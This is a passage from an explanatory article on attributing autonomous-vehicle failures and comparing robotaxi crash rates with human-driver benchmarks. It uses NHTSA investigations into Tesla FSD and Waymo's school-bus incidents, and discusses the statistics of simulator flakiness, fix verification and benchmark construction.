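One reason is that simulators don't always give the same result for the same input. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated tests in two widely used open-source simulators with five different test setups. Inconsistent results were common and large enough to affect the outcome of automated searches for failures. Machine-learning classifiers identified the unreliable tests fairly well from a single run, with F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three of the setups (the F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). Chance and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines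 Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found that repeated runs of the same scene in CARLA, a popular simulator built on a game engine, could diverge, especially after a collision or when the computer was heavily loaded.

Suppose a simulated crossing fails in 30% of identical runs. An engineer who sees it fail, removes a truck from the scene and reruns it once will see a success 70% of the time even if the truck is irrelevant. Running each version many times solves this, but rare failures require many more runs. If the original scene fails in 4 runs out of 100 and the version without the truck fails in 1, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time if the truck had no effect. Reliably distinguishing 4% from 1% takes about 425 runs of each version. Testing the original scene and five versions that each change one factor would therefore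 take about 2,550 runs, and testing all 32 combinations of the five factors would take about 13,600.

The "but for" test has another problem, which even a perfect simulator wouldn't solve. Suppose low sun makes the signal unreadable and a truck also hides it. Removing either one alone would still leave the car unable to read the signal, so the test would count neither as a cause. The test can also count far too many conditions as causes. If the car had set off ten seconds later, it might have met a green light, but departure time is useless as an explanation because changing it wouldn't make other crossings safer.

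For engineering purposes it is therefore usually better to think of a cause as something that raises the probability of failure. In the case-control example, the car fails 3.5 times as often in low sun. If that ratio is right and confounding isn't responsible, the share of low-sun failures that wouldn't have happened without the sun is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{3.5}\approx 71\%$$

If low sun never prevents a failure, it caused 71% of the 12 failures in low sun, or about 8 or 9. The other 3 or 4 would have happened anyway. Nobody can tell from these numbers which failures the sun caused, so a company can establish a cause for its failures in general and still be unable to explain a particular one.

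### The same intersection in Joppa

Failures that recur under the same conditions are much easier to study. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is supervised driver assistance despite its name. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency had 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involved three kinds of behaviour:

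| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Media reports | Company crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or starting to run a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Some reports belong in more than one row. All six company reports in the top row describe a car that entered the intersection against the light and hit another vehicle. Four of these crashes caused injuries.

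Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA wrote that "the problem may be repeatable". It didn't give the number of incidents at Joppa, but a rough calculation suggests that even two would be unlikely by chance. The US has about 300,000 intersections with traffic signals. If 25 red-light incidents were spread over them at random, the chance that any two would share an intersection is about 0.1%. Traffic is far from evenly spread, but even if the incidents could only have happened at 10,000 busy intersections, the chance would be about 3%.

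So something about Joppa probably made the failure more likely, though one driver may report several incidents, and people who hear about a failure may go there to see it. A place where a failure recurs is useful to engineers even before they know the cause. If a car fails there 1 time in 10, 30 passes give a 96% chance of recording at least one failure, with full data on the signal, the map and the car's plan.

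Knowing that a failure recurs doesn't show what causes it. In at least some of the red-light reports, the car had apparently stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) presents this as a sign that the software recognized the signal but made the wrong decision. That is possible, but a car could also stop correctly and then mistake another lane's green arrow for its own. In some complaints, the car failed to detect or display the correct signal state. The data NHTSA has requested could distinguish between the two explanations.

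NHTSA also wrote that it understood Tesla had acted to address the problem at Joppa, but it didn't say what Tesla had changed. A local correction would be right if the cause was local, such as a map error. But if Joppa's layout happened to trigger a general weakness, a local correction would remove the best place to observe that weakness and leave it in place at every similar intersection.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 company crash reports, 80 in all. That was up 38% from 58, although Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) calls it a 60% jump. The increase doesn't show that the cars were getting worse, because publicity encourages people to report incidents, including old ones. Outsiders also can't tell whether Joppa's problem came back. According to EVMagz, NHTSA didn't disclose where the new incidents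 had happened, and Tesla's own submissions are heavily redacted.

The 80 reports can't give a failure rate either, because most drivers who brake when the car starts to run a red light presumably don't report it to the government. Electrek mentions Tesla's claim of more than 8 billion miles driven with the system, which would mean about one report per 100 million miles. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to search its own records for incidents and to state the monthly miles driven with the system engaged.

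That search shows how much work it takes to attribute failures even when the cars record almost everything. Keyword searches returned so many irrelevant records that Tesla still had 8,313 to check by hand in January, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for only 10 incidents a week, so 80 would take eight weeks. NHTSA then moved the deadline for vehicle data and video to 9 March in a February memo, and the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April in a memo of 4 March. The last detailed crash narratives were due on 17 April, according to a memo of 20 March. In early September 2026, Sina reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA defect investigation, and that there had been no recall.

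In February 2023, Tesla recalled cars with the beta version of the system because it could act unsafely around intersections, for example by going straight through from a turn-only lane, according to the recall summary published by NHTSA (2024). The table above shows the same behaviour more than two years later. This is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because Tesla had replaced much of the software in between. The original defect may have survived the fix, or the new network may have learned a similar mistake by itself.

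### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists only this incident.

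NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before the one in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week, so its cars had presumably met a great many stopped buses. If a weakness in the software caused the Atlanta failure, it probably had many earlier chances to cause others. There would have been little reason to expect others if the cause had been an extraordinary coincidence.

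Texas officials said Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo said it had found a software issue that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November, said its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service near schools. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

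On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. From the street, the incident looked much like the earlier ones, but its cause was probably different. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The day was clear and dry, so bad weather doesn't explain the error. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

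Several causes pass the "but for" test here. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. If the software had treated extended stop arms as decisive, it wouldn't have needed to ask. A differently worded question might also have produced a different answer. Each cause suggests a different fix, and adding bus images to the training data would not prevent an agent's mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

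Waymo cars passed Austin school buses again on 14 January, when the bus was on a special-needs route, and on 25 March, in an incident the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall didn't fully solve the problem, and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo maintains that its updates "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour. The company met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The district has reported thousands of school bus passing violations this school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet,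 though humans also drive far more miles there.

### Checking that a fix works

Suppose a car fails at 1% of crossings of a certain kind, and the company releases a fix that does nothing. The car still has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 retests in a row, which the company could mistake for evidence that the fix worked.

By the rule of three, the company needs about 300 passes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1%. The exact number is 299, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%.

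| Failure rate before the fix | Chance that a useless fix passes 100 retests | Clean retests for 95% confidence that the rate is now lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | practically 0 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

Even 299 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate has probably fallen below 1%. If a fix halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the car would still complete all 299 without failing 22% of the time.

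The table also shows that finding the trigger reduces the number of retests needed. If the 1% failure rate comes entirely from heavy rain, where the car fails at 1 in 5 crossings, the company needs 14 clean retests in heavy rain instead of 299 in mixed weather. Even 299 clean retests in dry weather would not show that the fix worked, because the old version would pass them too. For the same reason, engineers should first make the old version fail. If it fails in 6 of 20 reruns of a scene and the new version fails in none of 20, the chance of such a one-sided result from a useless fix is about 1%. If the old version also passes all 20, the test can't show whether the fix worked.

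When a company can't reproduce a failure, it has to judge a fix by whether the failure happens again on the road. This makes a useless fix look better than it is, because companies usually make repairs after several failures close together. If 300 intersections each average 0.1 failures a month, one or two of them will have at least two failures by chance in a typical month, and those are the ones that get attention. Each of those has a 90% chance of no failures the next month, even if nobody changes anything.

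A company can also ask whether its fix would have prevented the failures it already knows about. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update for the problem may have helped in only three of them. Checking a fix against known failures is more demanding than looking for a month without failures, though it covers only failures that have already happened.

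The road record is informative about Waymo's school bus violations because cameras on the buses photograph passing vehicles, so violations are unlikely to go unnoticed. Waymo vehicles passed school buses 19 times in roughly 15 school weeks before the recall. At that pace, they would have done so about 15 more times in the 12 or so school weeks between the recall and 25 March, but the public record from that period contains only three passes. If three is the full count, the chance of so few at an unchanged rate is roughly 1 in 5,000. Even the chance of eight or fewer would be only about 4%.

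The comparison is rough because the NTSB may know of other passes, some of the 19 may date from after the November update, and the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered in each period isn't public. It still suggests that the update removed much of the problem, though the three later passes show that some of it remained.

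## Which human drivers should the system be compared with, and per what?

Waymo's cars and human drivers in Austin have both passed stopped school buses illegally, and we can't tell from the counts alone which are worse. Dividing each count by miles driven would help, but Lin and colleagues point out that such a comparison also depends on where and under what conditions each side drove, and on how researchers built the human figure, called the human benchmark. Nobody has published a human benchmark for passing school buses. There are several for crashes, and the highest US figure below is more than ten times the lowest.

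### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Most comparisons involving Waymo start from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo. They combined police crash records with government mileage estimates for 2022.

The first step is to choose an outcome, and the simplest is any police-reported crash. The national rate of these crashes is the wrong number to compare with a robotaxi fleet's crash rate. The US had 5.93 million of them in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles.

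Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, a rate of 0.5 per 100 miles. Suppose an automated car also drives 100 miles and collides with somebody outside its fleet. The company records one crash in 100 miles, which looks twice as bad, even though each of the two people also had one crash in 100 miles.

The solution is to count crashed vehicles. The 5.93 million crashes involved 10.53 million vehicles, or 1.78 per crash, which gives the human rate of 3.3 per million miles used earlier. A fleet with 2.5 police-reported crashes per million miles would look 35% worse than human drivers if compared with their crashes per mile, but 24% better if compared with their crashed vehicles per mile. Scanlon and colleagues found that five earlier studies, including the one by Banerjee and colleagues on takeovers, had mistakenly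 used crashes per mile as the human rate.

Death rates have a similar problem, because the usual US figure counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. For passenger vehicles on surface streets, the rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 18.0 per billion miles nationally, 24.2 in Phoenix, 23.5 in Los Angeles and 39.5 in San Francisco. At the three city rates, human drivers covering Waymo's miles in those cities would have been in about 7 fatal crashes. The earlier calculation, which used the national death rate, gave only about 3 expected deaths for the whole fleet.

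A test based on deaths therefore has a better chance of detecting a safer fleet than that calculation suggested. With 7 fatal crashes expected at the human rate, a fleet could have two and still pass the same test, and a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would pass about 83% of the time. Under a stricter two-sided test, a fleet could have only one, and the chance of passing would fall to 59%. These figures are rough because the San Francisco rate comes from 34 vehicles in one year. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since produced local figures for the 50 most populous US urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*.

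Waymo objects to counting injured people per mile because the rate would fall as a fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before. Two of the fleet's cars would more often be in the same crash, so the same injured people would be spread over more of the fleet's miles. The federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured.

### How each correction moves the rate

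The table follows the benchmark through the remaining steps, in police-reported incidents per million miles until the last two rows.

| | US | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Crashed vehicles | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Cars and light trucks only | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The same, on surface streets only | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
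| Adding unreported crashes, lower estimate | 8.9 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Adding unreported crashes, higher estimate | 19.8 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

(Each city column covers the whole county.)

Almost every step raises the human rate, which makes an automated fleet look better. That is a good reason to check a paper by Waymo employees carefully, but the first four rows are well justified. Counting vehicles is arithmetic, and leaving out heavy trucks, motorcycles and freeways makes sense for a passenger-car fleet that drives only on surface streets.

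The last two rows are much less certain. If a share $u$ of crashes goes unreported, the correction multiplies the reported ones by

$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so police-reported counts have to be multiplied by about 2.5 and 1.5 to estimate the totals. A Virginia Tech study of recorded driving found that 84% of property-damage crashes went unreported, which raises that multiplier to 6.25. Both estimates are uncertain. NHTSA's depends partly on a telephone survey that set no minimum for what counted as damage. In the Virginia Tech study, researchers judged from video and sensor data whether damage exceeded $1,500, and relied on the volunteers to say whether anyone had filed a report.

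(Waymo's safety page gives the NHTSA figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The published benchmark can only be reproduced with 59.7%, so the larger number is presumably a typing error. It would raise the national rate from 8.9 to 11.3.)

Another weakness of the San Francisco column is that its police-reported benchmark is likely too low. California doesn't require local police to submit property-damage crashes to the state database, and some agencies submit few or none. Injury crashes account for 68% of the crashed vehicles in San Francisco's records, compared with 29% nationally. Some of this difference may be real, since a dense city has more pedestrians who could be injured, but many minor crashes are probably missing from the records.

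Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing more severe outcomes, such as airbag deployment, because fewer of those crashes go unreported. But even severe crashes are sometimes missing from police records. When San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists who were severely injured. Waymo applies no correction to its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, so they probably understate human crash rates and make Waymo look worse by comparison.

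### What companies report

Companies with automated fleets have had to report far smaller events than human drivers do. Drivers must generally tell the police about an injury or about damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona. Pennsylvania instead requires a report when a vehicle has to be towed. Until 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report damage of any amount. According to IIHS, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash.

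The amendment that took effect in 2025 brought the damage thresholds closer together, but companies still have strong business reasons to report every qualifying crash, while people often keep quiet to protect their insurance premiums. Automated cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light bump can cause more than $1,000 in damage. A fall in reported minor crashes after 2025 may reflect the new rule rather than better driving. Airbag and injury crashes have stayed reportable.

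Whether a comparison includes very minor collisions matters a great deal. In 41% of the collisions reported on Waymo's page, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, ran their any-damage comparison with and without such contacts. Removing them cut the count by about half and made the results, which had been mixed, mostly clear.

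Researchers can therefore raise the human count to include minor crashes, or limit the company's count to crashes that a person would have reported. IIHS researchers took the second approach. They coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if, for example, someone complained of pain but then left the scene, and as reportable whenever an airbag deployed.

This method avoids the underreporting multiplier, but it relies on judgment and on the companies' own descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gave a language model written rules for the same task. Of the crashes that IIHS used, the model rated 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. Using the model's ratings instead of IIHS's would raise a fleet's crash rate by about a quarter. The model also rated 18% of airbag crashes as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag.

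IIHS's method leaves unreported human crashes out of the benchmark but counts company crashes that a reasonable person should have reported, even if they might not have. It therefore probably understates how well the automated fleet compares with human drivers.

Some problems are specific to the federal data. A human-driven car that needs a tow is usually badly damaged, but fleet operators also tow cars with a broken sensor. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made backing collisions look ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human-driven ones. The excess disappeared when Jang counted only the other party's tows. Companies also label driverless trips differently. A researcher who keeps only the reports that list no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes from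 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined, because Cruise listed a remote operator.

To match police practice, Waymo also excludes its own reports of crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a valid parking space. This seems fair, because police records don't count such vehicles for human drivers either. But a crash that Waymo's car provoked without contact therefore appears in neither figure.

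### The same fleet in two cities

Waymo's current human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 55% lower than the human benchmark in San Francisco but 54% higher in Phoenix.

San Francisco's injury benchmark is 3.4 times Phoenix's, but its airbag benchmark is only 1.5 times as high. Low-speed collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which can injure people without setting off an airbag, may explain part of the difference between these ratios.

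A fleet that drives in several cities needs a combined benchmark, weighted by its own miles in each. Waymo's combined injury benchmark is 3.77. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles used in it but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would be expected to have, so if San Francisco's benchmark were 20% too high, the expected total would be about 10% too high. The combined benchmark also changes as the fleet's mix of cities changes. It was 2.80 when Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles. Since then, San Francisco's share of the miles has grown, Waymo has added Austin and Atlanta, and the benchmarks for the original cities have risen (San Francisco's from 5.82 to 6.71).

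Crash rates also differ within a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, adjust for this by dividing a county into small areas and weighting each area's human crash rate by the fleet's share of miles there:

$$B=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the human rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the fleet's miles driven there.

Suppose human drivers in a county have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3.6. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with the human rate for that mix, which is 6.8. Comparing it with the county rate would make it look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

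Adjusting the human crash rate to match where the automated cars drive can raise or lower it. According to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch moved the cars into denser areas, the matching human rate was over 30% above the county's. Using the county rate throughout would therefore have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

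Waymo's published benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because its mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used a new mileage source to fill this gap. Waymo (2026) reports that, with place, day and hour matched, 53% of the injury crashes it avoided would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am.

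Weather, by contrast, may favor the automated system. As of 2023, Waymo's driverless service did not operate in heavy rain or thick fog, while the human benchmark included crashes in those conditions. The effect is probably small in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it could be large for a fleet that stopped for snow in a colder city.

Police databases appear months or years after the crashes, so researchers often compare this year's robotaxis with drivers from an earlier year.

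### Which drivers?

All the benchmarks so far describe everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or 17 years old. Comparing a fleet with this group answers the public safety question of how the number of crashes would change if these cars replaced average human driving, mile for mile. Safety researchers have traditionally asked the same question about airbags and automatic braking.

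Many people want to hold a machine to a higher standard. If human drivers crash partly because some of them are drunk, a system that merely beats the average may still be worse than a sober person paying attention. The difficulty is that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert. The transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated a "model driver" rate indirectly, using studies of recorded driving to work out how much impairment and distraction raise the risk. In a simplified version, if a share $s$ of miles is impaired and carries $R$ times the risk, the rate for the remaining miles is

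$$r_0=\frac{r}{1+s(R-1)}$$

where $r$ is the overall rate. If 10% of miles were five times as risky, the careful driver's rate would be 29% below the average. A fleet 20% better than average would then be worse than a careful driver, and a fleet 80% better would still be far ahead. The choice between these two benchmarks therefore matters most when a system is only slightly better than people.

Nights are dangerous partly because more drivers are drunk or tired, so adjusting the human benchmark for time of day adds more of those drivers to it when the fleet drives at night. This is right for estimating how many crashes a fleet prevents, but not for judging whether it drives as well as a careful person at 2 am.

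Waymo's simulated collision-avoidance tests, described earlier, use an attentive driver as the standard, but calculating a crash rate for such drivers would again require mileage data that nobody has.

For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber, the relevant human drivers are professionals. Cruise took its main benchmark from the ride-hail study mentioned earlier, according to the company's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*. That study, in which Cruise's owner General Motors took part, covered 5.6 million miles and found 65 crashes per million. Scanlon and colleagues estimate only 10.5 to 17.6 for all drivers in San Francisco, where the ride-hail study also took place, and say they can't tell whether the study counted smaller contacts or their own corrections are too low. Ride-hail drivers might crash more often because they make many stops in busy streets, but a fourfold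 difference probably comes mostly from how crashes were counted. Using this benchmark without knowing the smallest contact it counts would be unwise.

The age of the car matters as well, because Waymo's cars are recent models while many human drivers have cars without automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, therefore added a benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's claim rates were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injury than those of all cars, and 86% and 90% lower than those of the newer cars. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. The adjustment changes Waymo's result little because its advantage is so large, but it could erase a 15% advantage.

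Insurance data also measure a different outcome, because Swiss Re counted third-party liability claims, which depend on who was responsible. The police-based benchmarks count every crash a vehicle was in, including those in which someone hit it from behind. Liability claims are suited to studying how the system behaves, and police-based counts to studying how many people get hurt around it.

### Miles, rides and empty cars

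Nearly all published benchmarks use miles as the unit of exposure. Scanlon and colleagues' consensus paper justifies this with criteria from insurance, where a good unit should be proportional to expected loss, easy to measure and verify, and customary. Miles meet the last two criteria well but the first only roughly, because a mile on a freeway carries much less crash risk than a mile on a city street.

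Subtracting the national surface-street figures for 2022 from those for all roads leaves about 1.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million freeway miles, a third of the surface-street rate. For the counties containing Phoenix and San Francisco, the same subtraction gives about 3.2 or 3.3. National freeway figures would therefore be a poor benchmark for a robotaxi service that expands onto urban freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate freeway and surface-street benchmarks for several urban areas. Waymo still leaves freeways out of its published comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

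Combining data from freeways and other roads can make a system look safer when it is not. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its more highly automated cars crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones. People had driven the more automated cars more on freeways, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 10%.

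Empty miles are harder to handle. In the California filings described earlier, Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only about 52% of the miles they drove. A private car always has at least its driver aboard, though human ride-hail drivers also cover miles without a passenger.

Suppose a robotaxi ride replaces a trip in someone's own car. The robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles, including empty miles, for each mile of the journey. Waymo's nationwide rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven then becomes about 1.3 per million miles of journey, which is about 66% below the benchmark of 3.77 instead of 82% below it. This assumes that the California share of empty miles applies elsewhere.

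If Waymo's cars crash 82% less often per mile than human drivers, they reduce total crashes as long as at least 18% of their miles replace human driving. With 48% of the miles empty, about a third of the rides would have to replace car trips of the same length, while the rest could replace walking, buses or staying at home. This condition seems likely to hold, but by a much smaller margin than Waymo suggests. Waymo argues that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by increasing total driving by over 80%, which isn't quite the right condition.

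Empty cars also lower the injury rate directly, since nobody inside can get hurt. Jang found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved a car without passengers. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with a passenger, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Occupancy therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. This adjustment is approximate, because cars with passengers may take different routes at different times. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is fairly strong evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction.

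Someone comparing robotaxis with buses would want a rate per passenger-mile, which counts two people riding four miles as eight passenger-miles. But there are no good public data on human trips to match police crash records, so comparisons per trip or per passenger-mile usually need an assumption about trip length.

A rate per crossing would suit the car that fails at 1 intersection in 100, but nobody counts how many intersections people cross. Human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be expected to have 404 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections. At two crossings per mile, as in the earlier example, that is about one crash per 1.3 million crossings. The number of crossings is a guess, so the true figure could easily be twice or half that.

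### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, set out fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated fleets with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The fifteen authors come from universities, insurers, research institutes and industry, and seven of them worked for companies developing automated vehicles. In short, their recommendations are:

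1. Align the crash data and the exposure data on both sides.
2. Aim for accuracy, and where bias may remain, test its effect or understate the automated system's safety.
3. Prefer outcomes that can be measured directly, such as airbag deployment.
4. Consider transforming the data, for example to correct for underreporting, where direct measures fall short.
5. Quantify the uncertainty.
6. Name every data source.
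7. Summarise how the automated and benchmark driving differ.
8. Describe the deployment, including where it took place and whether a person was supervising.
9. Explain the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.
10. State the limitations.
11. Build on earlier research and justify what the study covers.
12. Ask a clear and specific question.
13. Draw only conclusions that the design supports.
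14. Be careful when inferring severe crashes from minor ones.
15. Give rates as incidents per mile, not miles per incident.

The last item matters because miles per incident can mislead. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

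The checklist requires studies to match units and account for reporting differences. It only recommends accounting for differences in exposure, such as place and time of day, perhaps because the mileage data for human drivers often don't exist. A study could therefore compare night-time taxi driving with a round-the-clock average and still meet the requirements, if it discussed the problem and leaned towards understating the system's safety.

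The checklist doesn't say which human drivers to use, but it rejects "Is this system safer than human drivers?" as a research question because the question leaves out the outcome, the place and the people in the benchmark. A better question, according to the checklist, would be something like whether a particular system has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area. An ISO working group is now developing an international standard that draws on the checklist.

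## What have the comparisons with human drivers found?

The best-supported finding is that Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in the same five US metropolitan areas.

Waymo estimates that, over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than they would have had at the human benchmark rate (3 against about 58), 82% fewer with any reported injury (183 against about 1,024), and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle (80 against about 437). If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% intervals for these reductions are 85% to 99% for serious crashes, 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 77% to 85% for airbag crashes. The counts include every such crash in which something hit the car or the car hit something, whoever was at fault.

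The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate does. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

### Intersections and other crash types

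Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. The intervals in the table again treat the benchmark as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
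| Sideswipe or other lateral contact | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Secondary (first impact was between others) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and intersections account for 389 of these, or 46%. Excluding intersection crashes, the overall reduction would still be 73%. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections in 271.3 million miles, or one per 18 million miles. At the earlier guess of two crossings per mile, that is one per 36 million crossings, compared with one per 1.3 million for human drivers.

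The 36 million crossings may include mistakes that the count leaves out, such as running a red light on an empty street, illegally passing a school bus, or blocking an intersection without anyone getting hurt.

Waymo's cars do least well, relative to human drivers, in crashes that other people start. Software can't do much about an oncoming driver who crosses the centre line, for example. The cars had 95% fewer airbag crashes at intersections than expected for human drivers (12 against 241), but they had 9 head-on airbag crashes against 13 expected, and 19 secondary ones against 30. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant.

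The main peer-reviewed analysis of this kind is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into eleven types and built the human benchmarks from state mileage and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly, according to Jang. Waymo's safety page uses the same methods and shows the same pattern over 271.3 million miles, nearly 80% of them driven after the study.

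Waymo's airbag crash rate may have improved over time. It had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the benchmark at the time. That leaves 46 in the next 200 million miles, about half the earlier rate, while the benchmark barely changed. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large, but better software, a different mix of streets, or later corrections to the early count could all have contributed.

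### A count by outsiders

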